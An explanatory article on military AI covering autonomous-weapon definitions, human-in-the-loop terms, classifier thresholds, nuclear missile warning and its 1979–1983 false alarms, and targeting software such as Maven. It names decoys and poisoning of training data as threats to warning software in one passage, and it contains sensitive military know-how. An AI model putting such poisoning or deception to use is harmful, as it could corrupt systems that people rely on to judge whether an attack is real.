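# Military AI in warning systems, targeting and autonomous weapons, and whether machines can replace soldiers

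## What is an autonomous weapon, and what does "human in the loop" mean?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages (attacks) targets without further human intervention. Armed forces are putting artificial intelligence (AI) into such weapons, into warning systems that detect incoming missiles or air attacks, and into software that helps staffs find and choose targets. The weapons, often called "killer robots", have drawn the most public argument. States have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. The Turkish outlet Anews reported in *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) that the treaty's review conference agreed in November 2026 to continue discussions for another two years, but not to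 open the negotiations on binding rules that many countries wanted.

Much of the disagreement concerns what a person does during an attack, and at which moment.

### The steps of an attack

Militaries divide an attack into six steps, known as the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. One example is an attack on a howitzer, a long-range artillery gun, that its crew has hidden at the edge of a wood.

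The first step is to find the gun. An analyst may spot it in drone video, or a radar may detect its shells in flight and calculate where they came from. Software can also scan the video and draw a box around anything that resembles artillery, which helps when a headquarters receives more footage than its staff can watch. The next step is to fix the gun, which means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. An analyst compares the picture with maps and older images, and software can calculate coordinates from the drone's position, the camera's angle and a model of the terrain. Crews often move a gun soon after firing it, so an operator then tracks it by steering the camera or letting a program steer it by matching each video frame with the one before.

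In the "target" step, a commander decides whether to strike. This means judging whether the gun is worth attacking now, which weapon could reach it, who lives or works nearby and whether the law permits the strike. Software can rank the gun against other targets, propose a weapon and estimate how far the blast will reach, but its estimate of the danger to civilians can be no better than the data on where they are.

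A crew engages the gun by firing at its coordinates, or a pilot steers a small drone into it by video. If the radio link fails, the attack can be finished by terminal guidance, onboard software that steers a weapon to its target in the last stretch of flight. Somebody then assesses the result, perhaps with a program that compares images from before and after, and decides whether to strike again.

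Software exists for every one of these steps. However many of them are automated, the weapon is autonomous only if no person has to act between the choice of this gun as a target and the attack on it.

### In, on and out of the loop

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack before it happens. Even if software finds a howitzer, no weapon may strike it until an officer sees it on a screen, checks the identification and the surroundings, and gives the order.

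With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Suppose an armed drone is circling over the wood. Its software matches the gun to a stored target type and starts the dive, and an operator watching the video has perhaps ten seconds to call it off. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, the attack goes ahead, whereas a human in the loop would have had to approve it first.

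With a human out of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time. Here the drone flies into an area where the enemy jams all radio links, with an instruction to attack any howitzer inside a ten-by-five-kilometer rectangle during the next half hour. People still chose the rectangle, the type of target and the time period, and somebody launched the drone. But nobody saw the particular howitzer, or what was next to it, when the drone attacked. Anews notes that the person operating such a weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where.

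The border between "on" and "out of" the loop depends on how quickly a person can react as much as on the weapon's design. An encyclopedia entry, *Warfare* (2026), describes a sentry gun that fires at any moving object within a set area. The entry classes the gun as out of the loop even though its commander can switch it off, because once activated it selects and engages targets on its own, and a person monitors and reacts far more slowly than the machine does. It treats the difference between the two categories as one of degree.

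Sources use these terms inconsistently. *Warfare* uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human on the loop, while the Pentagon uses it for something close to a human in the loop. "Human in the loop" is also not a term of American policy. Before the Pentagon revised its rules in 2023, the Washington think tank CSIS pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the rules never used the phrase and did not require a human in the loop.

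### Competing definitions, and four weapons that test them

The United States Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, calls a weapon system autonomous if, after somebody has activated it, it can choose and attack targets with no "further intervention by an operator". Weapons that an operator can override also fit this definition, so a weapon with a human on the loop still counts as autonomous. The 2012 version had "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) observed, the revision dropped "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the meaning hardly changed.

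The Directive's other main category is the semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A specific target group is a discrete set, such as one particular formation of tanks, rather than a general class, such as a model of tank. An operator who selects "the battery at the edge of that wood" is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who selects "howitzers" is using an autonomous one. "Semi-autonomous" matches "in the loop" only roughly, because an operator can select all six guns of a battery at once, without approving each one separately.

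The line is harder to draw when the targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks presumed to be from that formation, it is unclear whether an operator has still selected the targets. The Directive doesn't resolve this, but that may change because in 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update it.

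Britain used a far narrower definition for some years. Its 2017 doctrine reserved the term for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed the Ministry of Defence to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that such a definition appears to serve a political aim, since it covers almost nothing that exists. The ministry softened the wording in 2022. Lundgren and Wood also criticise the American definition, which they call the standard view and which the International Committee of the Red Cross broadly shares. They argue that it includes landmines, anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and, read literally, even a combat dog. They propose limiting it to machines and using it only as a base, with terms added for the particular system and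 purpose under discussion.

A group of governmental experts in Geneva has worked on a common text. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage" a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. The table applies this draft, the American Directive and the old British doctrine to four weapons. One of them, the loitering munition, is an armed drone that waits over an area and dives on a target when one is found.

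| Weapon | US Directive 3000.09 | Geneva draft, December 2025 | British doctrine, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmine | Fits the wording, but the Directive does not apply to mines | Doubtful, since a pressure plate hardly "identifies" anything | Not autonomous |
| Homing missile fired at a chosen target | Semi-autonomous | Not autonomous, since a person selected the target | Not autonomous |
| Remotely flown drone | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Not autonomous |
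| Loitering munition sent to hunt a class of target | Autonomous | Autonomous, even though a person set the class | Not autonomous |

All three agree that a remotely flown drone is not autonomous, because a pilot chooses the target and carries out the attack. Some homing missiles switch on their seeker, the sensor in the nose, only after launch. The Directive treats these as semi-autonomous if the crew's procedures make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the chosen target in its field of view. The same missile would count as autonomous if the crew fired it into an area in the hope that it would find a target there.

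Definitions of autonomous weapons differ most over loitering munitions, whose classification can also depend on how a crew uses them. If an operator marks a howitzer on a screen and the munition only completes the dive, a person has selected the target. Just Security reports that the American company Anduril's Altius drones can carry out a whole mission alone, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final call. For official review, the Directive groups a weapon that can operate either way with autonomous weapons. A strike may therefore use a weapon designed to be autonomous and still have a person in the loop.

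The Geneva wording has since changed. Italy's mission to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that on 4 September 2026 the 128 parties to the CCW had agreed on basic elements of a definition. Lundgren and Wood quote the agreed text as covering systems capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Many delegations, including Brazil, Ireland, Mexico and Norway, had argued that the word "lethal" was unnecessary. One of their reasons, according to *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, was that the law of war does not classify weapons by lethality. Lundgren and Wood doubt that the loss-of-life phrase narrows the definition much, because a weapon built only to destroy equipment can still kill people with falling debris.

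### Autonomy without AI, and AI without autonomy

None of these definitions requires AI, except arguably the British one. A landmine follows a mechanical rule, detonating when the pressure on its plate exceeds a set weight. Israel's Harpy drone, in service since the early 1990s, seeks out and destroys radar transmitters, which a weapon can do by following fixed rules about the signals it receives. Conversely, a headquarters may use AI to search video, determine coordinates and rank targets while a person makes every decision to attack.

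AI makes it harder to foresee what an autonomous weapon will do. An engineer can write a land mine's rule in one line, and its failures are familiar, since a child's step can set it off as well as a soldier's. A program that has learned from examples to recognize howitzers has no rule that can be written so simply. Its designers know how often it erred on their test pictures, and they have to infer from this how it will behave over a different landscape, in snow, or when a crew has covered the barrel with branches.

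### How software recognizes a gun

An image classifier is a program that names the object in a picture. A computer stores a color photograph as a grid of pixels, each consisting of three numbers for the strength of red, green and blue. The classifier passes these numbers through many layers of arithmetic, multiplying them by stored values called weights and adding up the results. Early layers typically respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of these, such as a long tube above a pair of wheels. To set the weights, developers show the program thousands of pictures that people have labeled, and a training procedure adjusts the weights a little each time to reduce the error.

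The last layer produces a raw score for each label the classifier has learned. Suppose the scores for one picture are 3.0 for howitzer, 1.0 for truck and 0.2 for farm machinery. A standard formula converts them into shares that add up to 1. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives 0.84 for howitzer, 0.11 for truck and 0.05 for farm machinery, so the classifier outputs "howitzer" with a confidence score of 0.84.

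The score of 0.84 means an 84 percent chance that the object is a howitzer only if the developers have checked, on pictures like those from the battlefield, that labels with that score are correct about 84 percent of the time. The shares also have to add up to 1 whatever the camera sees, so a classifier with only these three labels will divide the total among them even for a wooden decoy or a stack of drainpipes.

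Somebody must therefore set a threshold, the score above which the system treats an object as a target. In an invented but plausible example, a drone films 1,000 objects, of which 20 are howitzers. A threshold of 0.5 might catch 18 of the 20 guns and also flag 49 of the 980 other objects. Nearly three in four flags would then be wrong, even though the program wrongly flags only one in twenty harmless objects, because harmless objects are so much more common than guns. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might cut the wrong flags to 5 but catch only 12 guns, leaving eight to go on firing instead of two. For a given classifier, moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Reducing both takes a better classifier or better pictures.

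### What the software is connected to

In a decision-support system, which is software that recommends targets or actions to a person who decides, a flag appears on a screen. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when developers built them largely from hand-written decision trees. Newer ones learn from data, and their uses include recognizing weapons, soldiers and vehicles in live sensor feeds. If the flag is wrong, an analyst with the time and inclination to check can still catch the mistake. In an autonomous weapon, the same flag can start the dive. Whoever set the threshold for a flag, perhaps months earlier and far from the front, has then already decided how many wrong attacks to accept for each gun destroyed.

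An early-warning system detects and assesses an incoming missile or air attack and alerts the people who must decide how to respond. But if its radar is connected to interceptor missiles that launch by themselves, the combination fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

### Three legal rules

A high confidence score indicates at most that the object is a howitzer, and the legality of attacking it depends on more than that. International humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, contains three rules that any attack must satisfy:

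- Distinction: attackers must direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- Proportionality: attackers must not strike if they expect harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precaution: those who plan and carry out an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and spare civilians, and must call the attack off if it proves to be unlawful.

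The GGE on LAWS wrote in its draft that the rules bind people and states, not machines. A classifier can help a good deal with distinction for the gun at the edge of the wood, since a howitzer is a military object almost wherever it stands. But an image of the howitzer isn't enough to assess proportionality, which depends on whether a family is sheltering in the farmhouse forty meters away and on how much this one gun matters to the battle that afternoon.

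## How is AI entering missile warning, and what does it do to the risk of a false alarm?

Officers who receive a warning of nuclear attack have half an hour at most to find out whether it is true, whereas an analyst who doubts a picture of a howitzer can often wait for a second drone. If the warning is a false alarm and the officers' country fires back, it will have started a nuclear war. AI can change both how often false alarms occur and how readily people believe them.

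### From launch to leader

The American warning chain is the best documented. US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, issued an instruction on missile warning in 2011 and released a redacted copy in 2018. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*, says a newer instruction may have replaced it but considers the main design as relevant as before.

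The warning chain begins with infrared satellites, which detect a rocket's hot exhaust. Crews at a ground station in Colorado turn the satellite data into reports. The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. Detection is picking out a launch from background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination is working out, from the launch site and direction of flight, whether the missile threatens the United States, its forces or its allies. Notification is passing the result to command centers, by computer or by voice.

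Radars in Alaska, Greenland, England, Massachusetts and California then search for the same missile. They detect radio echoes instead of heat, so whatever caused a false detection by the satellites is unlikely to cause one by the radars. Specialists call this check "dual phenomenology". According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat.

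Officers at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that watches the skies over North America, judge whether an attack is under way, and the command centers confer by telephone. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) describes the three levels of conference used in 1980. Duty officers held a missile display conference, often several times a day. A threat assessment conference brought in commanders up to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference brought in the president.

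All this has to happen within the flight time of a missile. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for an attack from a submarine. (Hays, a former Pentagon space adviser, is not the Hayes who analyzed the instruction.) According to declassified documents in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes of warning and the northern radars about 15, because a ground radar cannot see a missile until it rises above the horizon. Radar confirmation therefore comes about 10 to 15 minutes after the first satellite report. Robert Gates, a White House aide at the time and later secretary of defense, estimated that the president had three to seven minutes to order retaliation. If officers wait for the radars, that leaves them perhaps 8 to 12 minutes to assess the data,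 hold the conferences and send out any order.

Strategic Command applies a looser standard to warnings of shorter-range missiles fired at troops abroad. Under a doctrine called "assured" warning, crews report such launches as fast as possible, "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports". A soldier who takes shelter because of a false report loses a few minutes. In peacetime an operator must take two separate actions to release such a report, but in a crisis or war the site commander may reduce this to one. Hayes points out that the same satellites serve both kinds of warning, so a fault in them could affect both.

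The instruction treats the balance between missed launches and false reports as adjustable and states that the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated". The howitzer classifier has the same threshold problem, but a mistake in missile warning has far worse consequences.

### What is in service, what is on trial and what is planned

Computers have filtered American warning data since the 1950s. Hays describes how the first missile-warning radars used automated processing to find possible missiles among cluttered echoes, and how satellites in the 1970s automatically recognized infrared signatures. These programs follow rules that engineers wrote, and experts who met in Washington in early 2025 called them "classic AI". The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025), which summarizes the meeting, lists combining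 data from several command centers for early warning among their current uses. It adds that the United States is probably exploring machine learning, in which software derives its own rules from examples, for parts of the nuclear system.

Alerts also follow rules. As Saltini and colleagues explain, the system generates one when the data pass a preset threshold, such as a strong enough heat signature or a ballistic trajectory. In missile defense, algorithms in the AN/TPY-2, a transportable radar, separate a warhead from the objects around it. This is hard because a missile in space travels with its spent rocket stage, debris and sometimes decoys, and from far away several of these can look like one object.

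Machine-learning software is at an earlier stage. According to Hays, the Missile Defense Agency has experimented with AI that tells missile trajectories apart in cluttered surroundings, and developers are exploring its use to filter out space debris and reflected sunlight. In an older trial, around 2020, NORAD and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, built Pathfinder, a prototype that combined data from military and civilian air-surveillance radars using machine learning. It dealt with objects in the air, such as aircraft and cruise missiles, not intercontinental missiles in space.

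In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit sought bids for a much broader tool, the "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine". The unit wants software that combines live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports into one continuously updated picture of threats, Military Times reported. According to the solicitation, existing tools do poorly at distinguishing closely spaced objects and keeping their models of threats current. The new tool should display results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. It should also issue "confidence-scored alerts" that can feed an analyst in the loop, a human on the loop, or an automated workflow. Whoever installs it could therefore choose whether it advises an officer or drives another machine.

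Five seconds matter a great deal to an interceptor crew but much less in nuclear warning, where the longest delay is the wait for missiles to rise into the radars' view, which faster software cannot shorten.

The most ambitious plan is Golden Dome, the shield against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles that President Donald Trump ordered in 2025. It would include interceptors in orbit to hit missiles soon after launch. A large missile's engines burn for roughly three to five minutes, so a defense that strikes in that period has no time for a series of telephone conferences. According to Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making*, senior officers see a key role for AI in the command-and-control system, which is still being developed.

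A false alarm in a missile shield wastes interceptors, which is a reason to accept more automation there than in a decision to retaliate. But missile defense and nuclear warning are hard to separate because, as Hayes notes, the upgraded radars in Greenland, England and California both warn of nuclear attack and supply tracks to missile defenses. Software that engineers add for interception could therefore affect what nuclear commanders see. According to Hays, as of January 2026 the United States had made no explicit decision to put AI into the critical decision points of its nuclear command system. The experts at the Washington meeting thought much of that system was too old to run modern AI.

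### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed a large Soviet attack. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not on board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says missile crews also went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes.

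The attack on the screens was a simulation. According to the National Security Archive, engineers were running test software on NORAD's computers when it passed into the live display, and nobody could explain or reproduce how. The Archive calls the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. Officers dismissed the warning because the radar sites detected no missiles and because, after six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* also credits the low political tension at the time, which made officers skeptical from the start. Later research has questioned the well-known story in Gates's memoirs that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from waking President Jimmy Carter.

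The alarms of June 1980 came from a part that cost 46 cents. NORAD's computer continuously sent the other command centers a message giving the number of missiles detected, normally zero, as a way to check that the lines worked. A faulty chip began to replace some of the zeros with twos. Podvig has pieced together the night of 3 June from official accounts that do not fully agree:

- 2:25 a.m.: A screen at Strategic Air Command shows 2 missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200.
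- 2:27: The duty controller there sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines.
- 2:28: NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything. The screen soon clears, and the crews shut down their engines but stay aboard.
- 2:31: The screen shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles.
- 2:37: A screen at the Pentagon shows 200 submarine missiles.
- 2:39: The Pentagon's duty officer calls a missile display conference. A screen then shows 220 missiles that have supposedly already struck.
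- 2:49: The duty officer raises the call to a threat assessment conference, although a Senate report found that by then every command post thought the data false.
- 2:51: The airborne command post of American forces in the Pacific takes off.
- 2:58: Strategic Air Command ends its alert, 33 minutes after the first false reading.

An intercontinental missile takes about as long to arrive. The satellites and radars had given correct readings throughout, and officers could see some of this data directly on a separate display, but the false numbers kept the alert going.

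The fault returned three days later, after NORAD had returned its computers to the same configuration to try to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their planes again. That afternoon, a White House aide reported in the memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) that the information was "almost identical" to that of 3 June. Within about four minutes, NORAD had said there was no attack, but Strategic Air Command took another 13 minutes to stand down. NORAD then switched to a backup computer with different hardware and software, and later changed the format of the message.

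In the third case the sensors themselves were wrong. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's new warning satellites reported one missile launch from the United States and then four more. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket plumes. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the satellite control center, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he did not trust a system so recently put into service. Ground radars later detected no missiles. Podvig, who has written about the episode elsewhere, warns that the real story is somewhat more complicated.

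Better pattern recognition might have prevented the Soviet false alarm, since learned software can excel at tasks like telling a reflection from a missile plume. It would not have prevented the American false alarms, in which the sensors worked and the fault was in the computers between them and the officers. Software that fuses data would sit in the same place as those computers.

After these events, Harold Brown, the secretary of defense, told Carter to expect more false alerts but saw "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", because people checked what the machines produced. The political scientist Scott Sagan disagreed, according to the National Security Archive's summary, and argued that luck had also helped. If the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a crisis in relations, officers might have launched bombers or done worse.

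Podvig also has less confidence in the human safeguard. The officers' checklists were based on the assumption that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute, and none included the option of distrusting the screen. This is why he worries about AI. In 1980 an officer could call NORAD and ask whether the numbers were real, but if a complicated program had produced them, NORAD might not know either.

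### What an alarm is worth

How much to trust a missile warning depends on the quality of the detector and on the base rate, which is the share of real attacks among all the events the detector observes. That rate is extremely low. According to Podvig, American centers held 1,500 to 2,000 missile display conferences a year in 1979 and 1980 over real physical signals. They judged fewer than 100 a year to be potentially threatening, and none was an attack.

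An example with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose a warning system meets 1,000 ambiguous events a year and raises a false alarm on 1 in 10,000 of them. Suppose also that a real attack comes once in 1,000 years and that the system detects 99 percent of real attacks. Over 1,000 years it will meet a million harmless events and raise 100 false alarms, against an expected 0.99 real ones. The chance that any given alarm is real is

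0.99 ÷ (0.99 + 100) ≈ 0.0098, or about 1 percent.

This is an application of Bayes' rule, a theorem for updating a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ P(alarm)

Before the alarm, the odds that a given event is an attack are 1 to 1,000,000. An alarm is 9,900 times as likely if there is an attack as if there is none (0.99 ÷ 0.0001). Multiplying the original odds by 9,900 gives odds of about 1 to 101. The alarm makes an attack almost 10,000 times as probable, but there is still about a 99% chance that the alarm is false.

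A second sensor that also detects 99 percent of attacks may then confirm the alarm. If it is independent and repeats only 1 in 100 of the first sensor's false alarms, its agreement multiplies the odds that the alarm is real by another 99 (0.99 ÷ 0.01), which raises the chance from 1 percent to about 50 percent. But if it repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms, perhaps because the same computer processes the data from both, its agreement multiplies the odds by only about 2 (0.99 ÷ 0.5), and the chance rises from 1 percent to about 2 percent.

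| Arrangement (invented figures) | False alarms in 1,000 years | Real attacks signaled | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Second sensor, independent | 1 | 0.98 | 50% |
| Second sensor repeats half of the false alarms | 50 | 0.98 | 2% |
| AI cuts the first sensor's false alarms tenfold, but the second repeats half of the rest | 5 | 0.98 | 16% |

The last row is the most relevant to AI. Software that removed nine in ten of the first sensor's false alarms, but caused the two sensors to share half of their remaining errors, would make an alarm from both less trustworthy than before, at 16 percent instead of 50. In a test on the first sensor alone, the same software would look like a clear gain in safety. A single program that processes satellite and radar data together can create such shared errors, for instance if its developers trained it on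 the same simulated attacks for both. A combined confidence score can also hide the problem, because the officer who reads it can't tell whether two separate systems detected the missile or one strong signal outweighed a radar that detected nothing.

Fusion can avoid this result if the program takes into account how often its sensors fail together and discounts their agreement accordingly. Its designers need records of joint failures to do this, and these are scarce. NORAD told Senate investigators that its computers or communications equipment produced false information two or three times a year, but it did not record such events before June 1980. A safer design would keep at least one channel from sensor to officer that bypasses the shared software, as the direct displays did in 1980.

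The base rate, or at least leaders' estimate of it, also changes with the political situation. Suppose that in a crisis they put the chance of an attack this week at 1 in 100. The single sensor will register about 20 ambiguous events in the week, so the chance of a false alarm is 0.002 and the chance of a real one is 0.0099. An alarm is now 83 percent likely to be real, although the sensor hasn't changed. That result depends almost entirely on the figure of 1 in 100, which is a guess about an enemy's intentions. This puts a number on Sagan's point that the same false alarm would have been more dangerous in a crisis. It is also a reason for caution about tools that combine sensor data with intelligence reports, as the Defense Innovation Unit wants, because the guess can then enter the confidence score without the reader noticing.

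### Would AI make warning safer?

The best argument for AI is that it could give leaders more time. Hays suggests that clearer and more certain warning data would allow longer conferences among more people. If software could establish in the first two minutes that an apparent launch was only a reflection, nobody would have to wake a president or send crews to bombers. AI could also help crews handle the number of launches. A crew at the satellite ground station may see between 6 and 20 missiles on an uneventful shift, according to Hayes, but hundreds have flown in a day during recent wars in Ukraine and the Middle East. People tire and overlook things, both under that load and during long quiet nights, while a program does not tire and could catch a faint launch that a crew would miss.

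Leaders may not use the time gained to deliberate. Some participants at the Federation of American Scientists meeting feared that quick machine analysis would instead encourage quick decisions and speed up the conflict. They also observed that governments can gain decision time in other ways, such as changing doctrine, and that nobody had compared these with AI. A country that does not plan to fire before the first warheads land does not need to decide within 15 minutes whether a warning is real. The counterargument is that a first strike might destroy the country's land-based missiles or kill its leaders before it could respond.

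Decades of tests, space flights and wars have given developers plenty of real launches for teaching a program what a rocket plume looks like. But they have no example of a nuclear missile attack, so a program meant to judge whether a group of launches is one must learn from simulations, which contain only what their designers thought of. In 1960 a new radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, which its designers had not allowed for, and the system reported a missile attack.

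An adversary can exploit the same weakness. Hays lists decoys, false signals and the poisoning of training data among the dangers. Deception could hide an attack or simulate one. A program that many sensors share is also a more valuable target than any single sensor. Rule-based systems can be deceived too, but engineers can read the rules and find out which one failed.

AI can also create false confidence, because a score of 0.97 on a screen looks like a 97 percent chance of attack. In the example above, a properly calibrated score for an alarm from one sensor would be 0.01, however closely the signal resembled a missile. Nobody can check the calibration of such scores against real attacks, because there have been none. Officers may trust the number anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hays adds that the present warning satellites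 have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, and their data alone might be enough to wake the president. Many of the cheaper satellites that will join them lack that certification, he notes, and it is unclear how much weight to give their data.

The available evidence best supports using AI for tasks where mistakes are easy to discover and the data are real, such as distinguishing reflections from missile plumes or flagging a sensor that has begun to fail. It least supports using AI to give leaders a single score indicating whether their country is under attack. Using language models to advise leaders during a crisis raises further questions, which researchers have studied in simulated crises.

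### Pledges of human control

Four of the five nuclear powers that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes have promised to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France made such a commitment in 2022. In November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima that humans, not AI, should control the decision. Russia has made no such statement. The experts at the Washington meeting noted that the four have not agreed on what human control means in practice.

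The pledges have some value because they rule out a machine that launches by itself, an idea with some basis in fact. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if an American strike had killed the leadership. The National Security Archive describes it as semi-automatic: if the leaders were out of contact and nuclear weapons were exploding, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to missiles in silos. Perimeter might have satisfied the Lima statement, since those officers took the final step.

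The main objection is that the pledges don't cover the information on which people base their decisions. A president who orders retaliation because of a fused score of 0.97 has kept full control over the decision, in the statement's sense, but may have had no way to learn that the score was wrong. Podvig argues that keeping a human in the loop therefore guarantees little, because computers process the information that reaches leaders even without AI.

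American commitments go somewhat further. In the defense act for fiscal year 2025, Congress declared that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of communications from command authorities and the requirement of positive human action to carry out a president's order. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, went beyond this in a 2025 statement to senators, quoted by Hays, promising that a person would stay in the loop wherever an action is critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to warning. But an officer who only glanced at a fused score before passing it on would still satisfy that promise, and Cotton also said in the statement that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making".

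A pledge that covered information would have to be more specific. It could require, for example, that no warning of attack reach a president unless two kinds of sensor support it and no single program has processed data from both. Other governments would find this rule hard to verify because they cannot inspect the software. As a simpler first step, Hayes proposes that nuclear-armed states show one another their warning procedures. The terms in the American instruction are largely unknown even to allies, and an adversary who does not know what the United States means by two-source confirmation cannot tell how close a false alarm might bring it to a launch.

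## How do AI targeting systems produce targets, and what is known of their errors?

Targeting staffs have many real targets to find, and far more images to search for them. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review the images its satellites take in a day, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Armed forces therefore use software to sort the material and, increasingly, to propose what to attack.

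### From a satellite picture to a strike order

The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, became the main contractor. Military staffs see and use the project's results on a platform called the Maven Smart System. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS estimates that it now has about 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months.

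Suppose a truck carrying a missile launcher parks beside a warehouse in the desert. A satellite photographs it, and an aircraft monitoring radio signals picks up a transmission from the same area. Both reports reach Maven. In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. A computer-vision model, which works much like the howitzer classifier, finds the truck in the image, labels it and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen.

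Software also has to correlate the reports, or work out which ones concern the same object. Place and time are the obvious clues. If the photograph locates the truck to within 10 meters but the radio signal could have come from anywhere within 500 meters, the signal is consistent with the truck and equally consistent with every other vehicle in that area. A map that shows both reports under one symbol can make this weak match look like confirmation.

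The analyst accepts or corrects the label. The truck can then become a target nomination, which is a proposal to attack it that gives its location, its identification and the evidence. To pair the target with a weapon, an algorithm ranks the aircraft and launchers in the region, and a user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. People still have to weigh the danger to civilians and approve the attack. A user can then send the order from the same screen and watch the result on video. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand.

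Buildings often reach the target list from a database rather than from new images. Planners preparing a campaign retrieve the entry for a compound, which an analyst may have classified years ago. The software doesn't have to recognize anything in a new image at this step, so its accuracy at finding trucks doesn't prevent errors caused by outdated entries.

Few figures exist on how well Maven recognizes objects. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell to less than 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility. These percentages do not separate launchers that the software missed from harmless trucks that it flagged. An analyst who reviews only the objects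 it flags can rule out a harmless truck but will never see a missed launcher. CSIS believes that the system has improved dramatically since 2024, but gives no newer error rate.

### What language models add

Computer vision labels objects in pictures. A large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text and writes answers to questions, helps staff work with those labels and with written reports. An analyst might ask which warehouses a certain type of truck has visited in the past month, and then ask for several ways to attack the truck. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that language models can take in thousands of detections and find patterns over time. They can also help staff interpret an enemy's intentions. Palantir's tools let users ask questions about documents they have uploaded, and another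 feature helps with the rules on sharing intelligence with allies.

An unnamed official at the agency told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, the two gains would make it 50 times as fast. CSIS repeats the official's claim but cites no measurement for either gain.

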